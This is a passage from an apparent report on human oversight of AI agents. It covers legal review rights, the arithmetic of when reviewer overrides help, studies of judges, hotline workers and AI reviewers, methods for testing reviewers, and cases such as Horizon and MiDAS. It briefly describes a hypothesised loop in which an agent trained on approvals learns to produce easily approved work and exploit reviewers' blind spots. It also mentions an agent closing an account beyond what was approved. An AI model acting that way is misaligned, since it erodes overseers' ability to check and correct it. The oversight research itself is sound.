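Rights to correct data don't cover an agent's reasoning. Colorado lets people correct inaccurate personal data but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". If an agent handling an insurance claim made a faulty inference like the one in the refund case, the person harmed would have no data to correct. They would depend on human review, which would be available only if the insurer considered it commercially reasonable.

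It is also unclear which part of an agent's run a person must be involved in. The retailer's manager approved the goal, "settle returns, watch for fraud", but never saw this customer's case. That approval shouldn't count in California, where the reviewer has to analyse the output, or in the UK, where the person must be involved in taking the decision. The case is harder if a team lead carefully approves the fraud flag and the agent then closes the account on its own initiative. The closure probably needs its own review, because it is a separate change with its own effects, but none of these laws specifies this. Colorado's act avoids the question of involvement, but the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, criticises the act for ignoring how independently a system operates (FPF, 2026). The same duties apply to an agent that takes many steps alone as to a score that a person checks.

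Human intervention can also come too late. A stop button is useless if the agent finishes in under a minute, and a notice that arrives 30 days later can't prevent the payment company from acting on a fraud flag. Delaying consequential changes would meet Article 14 more convincingly.

General-purpose agents make it harder to determine who is responsible. The AI Act classifies most systems by the purpose their maker intended. An employer who uses an ordinary office agent to rank job applicants can take on the maker's duties, including the duty to build in a way to override and stop it. Colorado's law exempts a general chatbot if nobody markets it or sets it up for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them. But an employer who uses the chatbot to rank applicants may still fall under the law, and Barnes & Thornburg warn that this can happen without the company's knowledge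 when a recruiter uses a public AI tool. In both cases, the legal duty can fall on the employer, who is less able than the maker to change how the agent works.

A person harmed by someone else's personal agent may have no organisation to appeal to. If the gym incident had happened in the EU, Andrew Bird could have argued that the GDPR didn't apply to him, because it exempts purely personal activities. The gym would have had duties to the stranger on the waiting list, such as keeping the booking data secure, but it hadn't decided to cancel the place. The stranger would therefore have had a right to contest the decision under Article 22 only if a court treated the gym as having made it.

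## Whether human overrides improve decisions, and how to measure it

A company can comply with all of these laws and still make worse decisions, because a person who can correct an agent can also overrule it when it is right. Organisations that count only the errors their reviewers catch will overestimate how much review improves decisions.

### Two ways for a reviewer to be wrong

A reviewer can accept a wrong decision or override a right one, so even a reviewer who catches most of an agent's mistakes can increase the total number of errors. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors and reverses 4% of the 950 correct decisions fixes 30 errors but introduces 38, so the total rises from 50 to 58.

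Let p be the share of the agent's decisions that are wrong, h the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer reverses, and f the share of right decisions that she reverses. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

p × h > (1 − p) × f

or, rearranged:

h / f > (1 − p) / p

With 5% of decisions wrong, the right-hand side is 19, so the reviewer's overrides help only if she is more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. She is only 15 times as likely. She would break even with an agent that was wrong 6.25% of the time, and help with one that was wrong more often. The required ratio rises as the agent improves, so the same reviewer can go from helping to doing harm. If only 1% of the agent's decisions were wrong, she would need a ratio above 99.

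The condition treats all errors as equally costly, but they rarely are. Suppose the 1,000 decisions are all accusations of fraud, that withdrawing a false one prevents €200 of harm, and that withdrawing a true one costs a €140 refund. The reviewer then prevents €6,000 of harm and causes €5,320 of losses, a net gain of €680 even though she adds errors. At five minutes per case, that gain wouldn't pay for her 83 hours of work.

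How readily the reviewer reverses decisions matters as much as how well she can judge them. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study people watching for rare events, measures the two separately. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well she can tell wrong decisions from right ones. The criterion is how much evidence she needs before she reverses a decision. In the standard model, d′ = z(h) − z(f), where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. The reviewer above has a d′ of about 2.0. The table shows the effect of changing her criterion while her sensitivity stays the same.

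| When she reverses a decision | Errors fixed, of 50 | Correct decisions spoiled, of 950 | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only when nearly sure | 20 | 11 | 41 |
| As in the example | 30 | 38 | 58 |
| Whenever in doubt | 40 | 116 | 126 |

She does the most good in the row where she catches the fewest errors, so a manager who told her to be more vigilant would make things much worse.

AI reviewers can fail in the same way. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's criteria. The models were always shown the review that exposed the error, and they caught nearly every one. But one model also rejected 58% of the correct recommendations, and 96% when they came with a detailed account of the checking process. If 5% of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, even the lower rate would mean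 rejecting 551 correct ones to catch at most 50 errors. The extra detail barely affected the two Anthropic models. Testing only on planted errors would have made all five models look equally good.

### Child-welfare workers and judges

Researchers studied overrides of risk scores well before AI agents existed, and two of those studies followed professionals at work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. From August 2016, the workers who decided which calls to investigate saw a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault gave some families the wrong score, which let the researchers compare the score workers saw with the one they should have seen.

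The workers often corrected for the fault. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent an investigator in almost 60% of the cases where the true score was higher, and in about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest, so the workers seem to have picked the right ones. They were less successful at resisting scores that were too high. The software labelled the highest-risk families for investigation unless a supervisor agreed otherwise. The workers sent investigators to 66% of all the families with this label and 57% of those labelled by mistake.

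De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well because they could still hear the call and open the county's records, which held the correct data. The workers had also learned the job before the score existed. The study can't separate these explanations. Its benchmark is also the score the software would have calculated without the fault, which could still be wrong about a family.

Judges did much worse in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which studied 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States. The judges had to release most defendants while limiting misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests). An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant, and the judges overrode it in 18% of cases.

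Judges' overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so Angelova and colleagues could use the results of lenient judges to estimate how defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that judges didn't count as less accurate just because they preferred to release more people.

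On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. Judges who beat the algorithm overrode it at similar rates to those who did worse, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court administrator couldn't have told the two groups apart from their override rates alone.

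The judges differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker ones gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

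The hotline workers and the judges aren't directly comparable. Someone with the right records can find the discrepancy in a faulty score, whereas a judge who overrides a working algorithm has to predict behaviour better than it does. The judges also mostly decided from a written report, before a hearing that usually lasted under five minutes.

### What the experiments add

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when the person was the better of the two (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

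Two tasks from one of these experiments show the pattern. The AI was right 73% of the time in both. People recognised fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. They identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. Explanations and confidence scores, which designers often add to help people decide when to trust the AI, made no significant difference.

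These averages come from laboratory studies, most of which predate AI agents. But in over 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is how most companies arrange review.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. The researchers recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose between two applicants for a job or loan, 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals' pay depended on how well the applicants they chose had performed. A third of the professionals worked alone, a third had advice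 from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the advice could lead them to discriminate.

The warning didn't help. The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. On their own, they slightly favoured women. With the fair AI they favoured neither sex, and with the generic AI they favoured men. They still favoured Germans when they used the fair AI.

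Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, a tendency to ignore a system's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals ignored most of the advice. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. But the discriminatory advice still changed whom they chose. People can disregard most of a system's advice and still pick up its bias, so a high override rate is not evidence that they are filtering out the bias.

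The experiment greatly simplified hiring, and participants were paid by results, which gave them a reason to follow the generic AI because it predicted performance more accurately. Employers often have the same incentive, though. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why people improve so little on AI advice. The study tested more than 420 people and GPT-5-mini on knowledge, long documents and spotting deception. The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of items, so choosing between their answers could have raised accuracy above the AI's by at most 8.9 percentage points. Choosing by confidence raised it by just 0.4 points, because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right.

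The researchers then showed people the model's two most likely answers to the questions it was least sure of. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the gain was mostly on questions the AI got right. On questions it got wrong, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The participants were online volunteers, not specialists, and GPT-5-mini was far from the strongest model at the time. A stronger model would probably leave people even fewer errors to correct.

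*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrests. In roughly a third of cases, the person's first judgement differed from the AI's. In those cases, people switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. They were good at resisting bad advice mainly because they resisted advice in general, and good advice was more common than bad.

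Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which a person and the AI judge the case separately and, if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. They simulated the procedure by pairing decisions that people had made without advice. It was 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall, but needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

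The gain came from accepting more of the AI's correct answers. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, because people often make the same mistakes as the AI. An organisation that wants as many correct decisions as possible should prefer the separate judgements. One that mainly wants to avoid a particular error, such as calling an honest customer a fraud, might do better with a reviewer who sees the agent's decision and is inclined to doubt it.

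### When a person adds something

In these studies, people improved on the machine when they had relevant information it lacked or could see its mistake. Both were true of the hotline workers, who had heard the caller and had county records that contradicted the faulty score. Access to such information isn't enough on its own, since the weaker judges had the same report as the better ones but drew the wrong conclusions from it.

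The retailer's team lead is well placed by this standard if she can open the product page and phone the customer. If she sees only the two weights that the agent compared, she is like a judge second-guessing the algorithm from the same file, and her doubts are probably worth little. Errors that leave no sign are just as hard for specialists to catch, as with the programmers who missed most of the hidden defects in an agent's code.

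This suggests that systems should refer a case to a person when that person can find out something the agent couldn't, for instance because a source was missing or the customer has offered an explanation. Many systems instead refer cases when the model's confidence is low, but Xu and colleagues' results make that approach look unreliable.

### Five ways to check reviewers

Researchers argued in The Parliament Magazine that the EU's AI Act should require tests of human oversight. In their experiment, people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds of practice and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. An organisation therefore has to check whether its reviewers improve with experience, and no single metric is enough.

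| Measure | What to compare | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | How often reviewers reverse planted errors and known-correct decisions | It covers only errors that someone thought of planting |
| Review time | Time spent on complicated and simple cases | An open window may have nobody reading it |
| Override rate over a shift | Early and late hours, with cases in random order | Frequent overrides may be wrong ones |
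| Blind second review | Two people's answers to the same case | Both may make the same mistake |
| Random audit | The reviewer's decision and the result of a full investigation | It is slow, so samples are small |

**Seeded errors** are mistakes that an organisation plants among an agent's outputs to see whether overseers catch them. Anthropic's study planted one dangerous command for each of its 1,053 testers. The planted cases must look real and have no effect, so the retailer's software would have to intercept the result before it flagged or emailed anyone. They should come from mistakes the agent has made, which the retailer can collect from appeals and audits. They should also be rare, so that the test resembles ordinary work.

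A test also needs correct decisions, because if every decision contains a planted error, the best strategy is to reject everything. As another safeguard, Chen and colleagues recorded whether the AI reviewer named the criterion that the recommendation had broken, and it did so for 98% of the errors it caught. A retailer can do the same by asking for a short reason. If a team lead reverses a false accusation because "the customer seems nice", the retailer can tell that they didn't notice the coat.

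**Review time** should rise with the difficulty of the case. Mitchell and colleagues see a warning sign if review time stays flat as the agent's work becomes more complex, or falls while the approval rate stays the same. They also suggest tracking whether reviewers look for more evidence when the stakes rise. The retailer could log how often the team lead opens the product page before confirming an accusation.

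**The override rate over a shift** can reveal fatigue. If the team lead reverses 14% of accusations before lunch and 6% at the end of the day, she is probably tiring, provided the cases arrive in random order. If the difficult cases all come in the morning, the drop is not evidence of fatigue.

Override rates can change over time for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a contested election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon after the election, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that advice to be lenient made judges 30% to 40% more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. She suggests that a recommendation partly protects a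 judge from blame if the decision turns out badly.

In a **blind second review**, another person reviews some of the cases without seeing the agent's decision or the first reviewer's. If the two people often disagree, the rules may be unclear or one of them may be careless. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because the second person in Berger and colleagues' study often made the same mistake as the AI.

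**A random audit**, in which someone fully investigates a sample of cases, comes closest to the truth. The sample should include cases that reviewers confirmed and nobody appealed, because appeals alone leave the error rate almost unknown. An audit is also the only one of these measures that can uncover a kind of error nobody has thought of. For example, nobody at the retailer would have planted a partial return before the coat case.

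### A seeded-error test, worked through

The retailer's team lead reviews about 600 accusations of fraud a month. Suppose that over two months the retailer mixes 140 test cases into the 1,200 real ones. The accusation is wrong in 40 of the test cases, and a full investigation has already shown it to be right in the other 100. She reverses 26 of the 40 wrong accusations (65%) and 4 of the 100 right ones (4%).

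Both figures come from small samples, so they need a confidence interval, which is the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples:

(r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here r is the observed share, n is the number of test cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is 50% to 78% for 26 out of 40, and 1.6% to 9.8% for 4 out of 100.

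The retailer also needs the agent's error rate to tell whether her review helps. The random check in the earlier example put this at about 16%, or 96 wrong accusations a month and 504 right ones. At the observed rates, she corrects about 62 errors a month and reverses about 20 correct decisions. If both her true rates were at the bad end of their intervals, she would correct 48 errors and reverse 50 correct decisions. Both are unlikely to be that bad at once, so she very probably improves the decisions, though the test leaves a little doubt.

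Now suppose the retailer fixes the weight comparison and the agent's error rate falls to 5%. The same reviewer would correct about 20 wrong decisions a month and overturn about 23 right ones. The retailer should then ask her to reverse only clear mistakes, or send her only the cases where she can find new information.

A small test gives little information about one person's accuracy. A reviewer who catches all five planted errors could have a true catch rate as low as 57%. If the team lead's score fell from 65% to 45% in a second test of the same size, the drop could still be due to chance. Angelova and colleagues had about 600 real cases per judge and still found their estimates generally too imprecise to grade individual judges.

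A team's combined results are more useful than one reviewer's. If ten reviewers are each given 40 planted errors, there are 400 results, and a catch rate of 65% would have an interval of roughly 60% to 70%. The real interval would be somewhat wider, because the same person's answers tend to be similar. The retailer can use a test like this to find out whether its new screen works better than the old one, but not whether Anna is better than Tom.

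### Surveillance, targets and better agents

Mitchell and colleagues, who recommend most of these measures, concede that the measures are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data to evaluate staff. Reporting results only by team partly addresses this objection, and it loses little useful information because individual scores are imprecise. The organisation can also tell staff that test cases exist, show each person their own mistakes soon afterwards, and respond to missed errors with a break, a change of task or more training, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. These steps won't reassure everyone, because the records could still be misused later. Someone other than the reviewers' manager should hold the individual results and delete them once the reviewers have seen them.

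These measures also become less reliable once people have a reason to improve the number. A team lead with a target for overrides will find something to override. If she has a minimum review time, she'll leave the window open while she answers email. If she has a target for catching planted errors, she'll reject anything doubtful, which will show up as wrong rejections among the known-correct cases. Scoring missed errors and wrong rejections together is harder to game, because the easiest way to reduce one increases the other. She could still try to recognise the test cases, so the retailer has to keep making new ones.

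A falling override rate may mean that the agent has improved or that the reviewer is catching fewer of its errors. In the worked example, the team lead reverses 65% of the wrong accusations and 4% of the right ones, which is about 14% of the total. If the agent's error rate halved to 8%, she would reverse about 9%. She would also reverse about 9% if the agent stayed the same but she grew tired and caught only 35% of the errors. Seeded errors can distinguish the two cases because they measure her catch rate, which would be 65% in the first and 35% in the second.

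Both can happen together, because reviewers may become less careful as errors become rarer. The retailer therefore needs to run these tests more often after an improvement, even though they may seem unnecessary then.

### Feeding overrides back into training

Each override supplies a correction that an agent could be trained on, but the correction may be wrong. The reviewer in the opening example reversed 68 decisions, and 38 of her reversals (56%) were mistakes. An agent trained on them would receive more bad corrections than good ones.

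Approvals can also be a misleading training signal. Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve work that merely reads well, the developer counts each approval as a success, and training makes the agent better at getting approved. The agent may then produce confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim but reveal little. It could also learn which mistakes its reviewers tend to miss, without anyone intending this. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and haven't observed it in a deployed agent, but it would be hard to notice because approval rates would rise. They propose checking approvals against independent measures of how well people are reviewing, such as audits and seeded errors, before using the approvals for training.

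An agent trained on a correct override can still learn the wrong rule. Suppose the team lead phones the customer, hears about the coat and withdraws the accusation. If the training data contain only the two weights and her decision, the agent learns to accept any parcel that weighs half as much as the order, which helps real fraudsters. The agent needs the list of items the customer was returning, and the retailer can supply it with an ordinary software change and no training.

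An agent trained on overrides can also learn the reviewers' prejudices. The weaker judges gave more weight to race, and the hiring professionals chose partly by their own preferences about gender and nationality. If an agent learned these biases, they would affect every applicant, not just those assigned to a biased reviewer.

The retailer should therefore record with each override what the reviewer thought was wrong and what information she used. It should fix errors in data or software, and send disagreements about the rule, such as whether one light parcel should ever close an account, to whoever sets the policy. Only the remaining cases are suitable for training the agent, and only after a second person has reached the same decision without seeing the first reviewer's answer. A random sample of approved decisions should get the same check, or the agent will learn only from errors that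 reviewers happened to notice.

Reviewers also need feedback. The professionals in the hiring and lending experiment complained that they never found out whether their own decisions or the AI's had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases, and clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

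The retailer should keep some audited cases out of training so that it can test the next version of the agent on cases the agent hasn't learned from. It should also keep out the seeded errors, because an agent trained on them might learn to tell test cases from real ones.

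## Organisations that treated computer output as correct

Audits and seeded errors help only an organisation that is willing to accept that its software can be wrong. The UK Post Office, Michigan's unemployment agency, a Maryland school system and an English police force each acted on false computer output that somebody had already doubted or could easily have checked. The four systems were accounting software, a fraud detector, an image-recognition tool and a chat assistant, not AI agents. But how an objection is handled depends more on the organisation than on the technology, and an organisation with these habits would probably treat an agent's output the same way.

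### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999, the Post Office introduced Horizon, a branch accounting system that doesn't use AI. It records sales and payments and calculates how much cash a branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office treated the difference as a real loss and demanded the money from the branch manager, known as a sub-postmaster. Software faults had created many of these shortfalls. According to BCS (2025), the British professional body for computing, more than 900 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted between 1999 and 2015. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Wyn Williams, says the Post Office wrongly held many thousands of people responsible for losses that didn't exist.

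The sub-postmasters were the first to doubt the figures, and many have testified that the Post Office's helpline told them nobody else had the problem. RTÉ's *UK Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* reports Williams's finding that a number of senior Post Office staff knew the version in use until 2010 could make errors. Yet in every UK prosecution, the prosecutors stated or implied that Horizon's data was wholly reliable.

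The law made it easy to treat computer output as correct. Prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record once had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999, and the courts went back to presuming that a computer works correctly unless there is evidence that it doesn't. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that the Post Office had argued for the change, which took effect in 2000, the year the Horizon prosecutions began. Those prosecutions led to more than 700 convictions.

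Courts presumed that Horizon was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary, but that evidence was in technical records held by the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu. A sub-postmaster needed those records to show that Horizon was faulty, but needed some sign of a fault to persuade a court that the records were relevant. Jo Hamilton, one of those wrongly convicted, told Computer Weekly that the prosecution should have to prove the computer was working.

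The sub-postmasters made progress once they acted together. About 550 of them brought a case in which the High Court found, in 2019, that faults in Horizon had caused apparent shortfalls. The Court of Appeal began quashing convictions in groups, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute. The Post Office's chair responded to the Inquiry's first volume in July 2025 by apologising and admitting, in *We apologise unreservedly*, that the organisation "did not listen to postmasters". The remaining volumes are late. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* put the earliest possible publication date at September 2026 and reported that the police were waiting for the volumes before recommending charges.

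In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption that the computer was right. The consultation has closed and the government that launched it has left office, but no reform appears to have followed by December 2026, so courts in England and Wales still seem to start from that presumption.

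That assumption would fit an AI agent even worse than it fitted Horizon, because an agent can operate exactly as built and still reach a false conclusion. In the refund case, the scale, the order file and the agent's software all worked. A presumption of correct operation would therefore favour the retailer on each of those points, but it would not show whether the agent's conclusion was correct.

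### Michigan's MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, searched unemployment claims for fraud and issued findings without human involvement. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015. Claimants had to repay their benefits and pay heavy penalties, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

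Many of the false findings arose because the agency took an accurate figure for what an employer had paid someone over a three-month quarter and spread it evenly across the weeks. Suppose a worker earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven. Spread over 13 weeks, the pay comes to about $460 a week, so the worker seems to have had a job while claiming to have none.

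Accused claimants often couldn't object in time. The claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, which a federal appeals court ruled on in 2019, alleged that the system sent questionnaires to online accounts that some of them no longer used, and treated a failure to reply within ten days as grounds for a fraud finding. According to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency hadn't properly notified people of the accusations, so they missed the deadline to appeal.

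The auditor reported in February 2016 that only 8% of appealed findings had been upheld. The other 92% is the overturn rate for those appeals, although Open Minds describes it as an error rate. The state had to review its files to learn whether the unchallenged findings were correct.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed its fraud determinations in stages. In December 2016, Michigan Public reported on a review of some of the 53,633 cases, which found that 93% of those reviewed were wrong. If Open Minds' figure of 20,000 wrongly accused people comes from this review, the review covered about 22,000 cases. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) then gave results for 14,454 of a further 28,000 cases. The agency had overturned 6,872 of the 14,454 (47.5%), and wage averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals.

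The two rates are too different for either to represent the whole programme. Pooled, they suggest that about three quarters of the reviewed findings were reversed. Some of the people cleared may still have broken the rules, because the agency reversed a wage-averaging case unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers were often reluctant to do.

The agency had stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015, well over a year before the public learned of the 93% figure, and left them to trained staff. The averaging itself ended only when the US Department of Labor disallowed it. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants could seek damages, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement. Metro Times reports that the agency has since replaced the system.

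### The cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

In Baltimore County, by contrast, reviewers caught the error almost at once. The county's schools use Omnilert, software that searches camera images for objects that look like guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025 it flagged Taki Allen, 16, who was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice, holding a bag of Doritos. Omnilert's staff looked at the image and passed it on. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, a later lawsuit alleges that the alert had a confidence rating of 90%.

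The timeline below comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), except for the dispatch time, which is an allegation in the complaint.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police officer review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
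| 7:21 | Police send officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

Officers, many with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched Allen and three friends. The alert had been cancelled 17 minutes before, which left enough time to stop them.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated how the cancellation was missed. The Baltimore Banner reports that 15 people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened the alert through a link in a text message and enlarged the image. The Inspector General found that zooming in on a phone could lead a user to overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal said she noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the grounds.

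The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, says in *Four Black teenagers deserved safety… They were met with guns* that she had sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original alert. The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that she had overridden the cancellation (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*). School officials say she didn't know about the cancellation. Whether she knew could matter a great deal in court, but neither the software nor the dispatch procedure prevented her from overriding the cancellation or from acting without knowing about it.

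A cancellation has to change the alert itself. Here it arrived as a second message, which each of the 15 recipients had to notice and connect with the first. If the software had replaced the image with one stamped "CANCELLED 7:06 PM", the principal would have seen the stamp at any zoom level, and it would have appeared in the screenshot she allegedly took more than ten minutes after the cancellation. Until someone has reviewed an alert, the stamp should read "NOT VERIFIED". Fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 required a call to the police, so an unreviewed picture is weak evidence of a gun, even if it looks alarming.

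The system should also send alerts to fewer people. The school system said the principal received hers "for awareness purposes", and she had no part in deciding whether the alert was real. Someone in her position could receive the picture only after a reviewer has confirmed the alert, or not at all. The Inspector General recommended reviewing the number of recipients and having everyone use Omnilert's app, which shows all recipients the alert in the same format.

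Neither measure helps once an alert has left the system. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the Inspector General's finding that the schools lose control of notifications when the police become involved. The Lawyers' Committee rightly wants the dispatch system to record cancellations automatically, dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone, and officers to know that a call began with an AI alert. It also wants designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. That is sensible for an old alert, but a principal who sees a gun in person must still be able to call the police immediately.

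Officials at first defended the system. CBS News Baltimore's *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* quotes the superintendent as saying that "the program did what it was supposed to do". This is true only if "the program" covers nothing after the reviewers' decision. The district retrained administrators and police in November 2025 and accepted the Inspector General's recommendations. The Inspector General couldn't verify that the original training had taken place, because nobody supplied attendance logs. In November 2026 the four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and several officials. Omnilert rightly said in a statement about the lawsuit that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". No court has ruled on the students' allegations.

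### West Midlands Police and the match that never happened

In autumn 2025 West Midlands Police advised Birmingham's safety advisory group, a committee coordinated by the city council, about Aston Villa's 6 November match against Maccabi Tel Aviv. On 16 October the group recommended that away fans get no tickets. After public criticism, its chair asked the police for a written report to support "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The report, dated 24 October, stated that Maccabi's last match in the UK had been against West Ham in November 2023, but no such match had taken place. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) reports that a member of the force traced the claim to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it a hallucination.

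The doubts came from outside the force. On 23 November *The Sunday Times* reported that Dutch police didn't recognise parts of the report's account of disorder at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told MPs that the trouble there had been "greatly exaggerated". Craig Guildford, the chief constable, told the inspectors and the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee that the force had not used AI to prepare the report. By 14 January he had offered MPs a "profound apology" for giving them incorrect evidence, according to The Spectator Australia's *When will the West Midlands Police chief go?* (2026).

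Andy Cooke, then chief inspector of constabulary, listed eight inaccuracies in the report and linked only the West Ham match to Copilot. Most of the others exaggerated the disorder in Amsterdam. The report gave the number of Dutch officers deployed as 5,000, but the Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors it was 1,200. It described Maccabi fans throwing members of the public into a river, but the person thrown in was a Maccabi fan. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's advice. Officers expected trouble from the away fans and overstated the evidence for it.

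The Home Affairs Committee, which published its report *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) on 22 February, attributed more of the errors to AI. *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* (Harris, 2026) reports that the MPs had seen confidential evidence of further inaccuracies from Copilot. According to LBC, they also found that the force had failed to carry out "even basic due diligence". Checking a list of Maccabi's past matches would have quickly shown that the West Ham claim was false.

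The group had made its recommendation eight days before the report with the invented match, so it would be wrong to conclude that Copilot caused the ban. Cooke also found that the police briefing on 16 October didn't include that error, although he believed the commanders already had the inaccuracies in mind. The error most clearly affected the reconsideration. The group's chair had asked for robust information so that members could look at the decision again, but they received a less reliable account than they had heard the first time.

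The force could have checked such claims through its intelligence unit, but some of the material in the report never went through that unit, and the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. Cooke couldn't establish what the Dutch police had originally said, because nobody recorded the meeting and the officer who attended it had thrown away his handwritten notes.

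Guildford retired in January after the Home Secretary said she had lost confidence in him. The force suspended Copilot, which was still suspended in March, according to Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026). On 26 August the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three other officers and a member of staff. Guildford allegedly failed to ensure due diligence over the document, LBC's *Former West Midlands Police chief facing gross misconduct probe* reports. The staff member allegedly used AI to find the inaccurate information, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *West Midlands Police scandal must not be repeated, warn Jewish leaders*. The IOPC hasn't yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

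Suspending Copilot prevents another invented match, but it wouldn't have stopped officers from exaggerating what the Dutch police told them. Sending every factual claim through the intelligence unit might have caught both the invented match and the exaggeration.

### How common are failures like these?

We can't answer that question from these four cases, which are known only because they went badly wrong. A branch with correct accounts, or a cancelled alert that everyone noticed, would not lead to a public inquiry. Michigan's reviews give an error rate for one system in one period, so it can't be applied to fraud detection in general.

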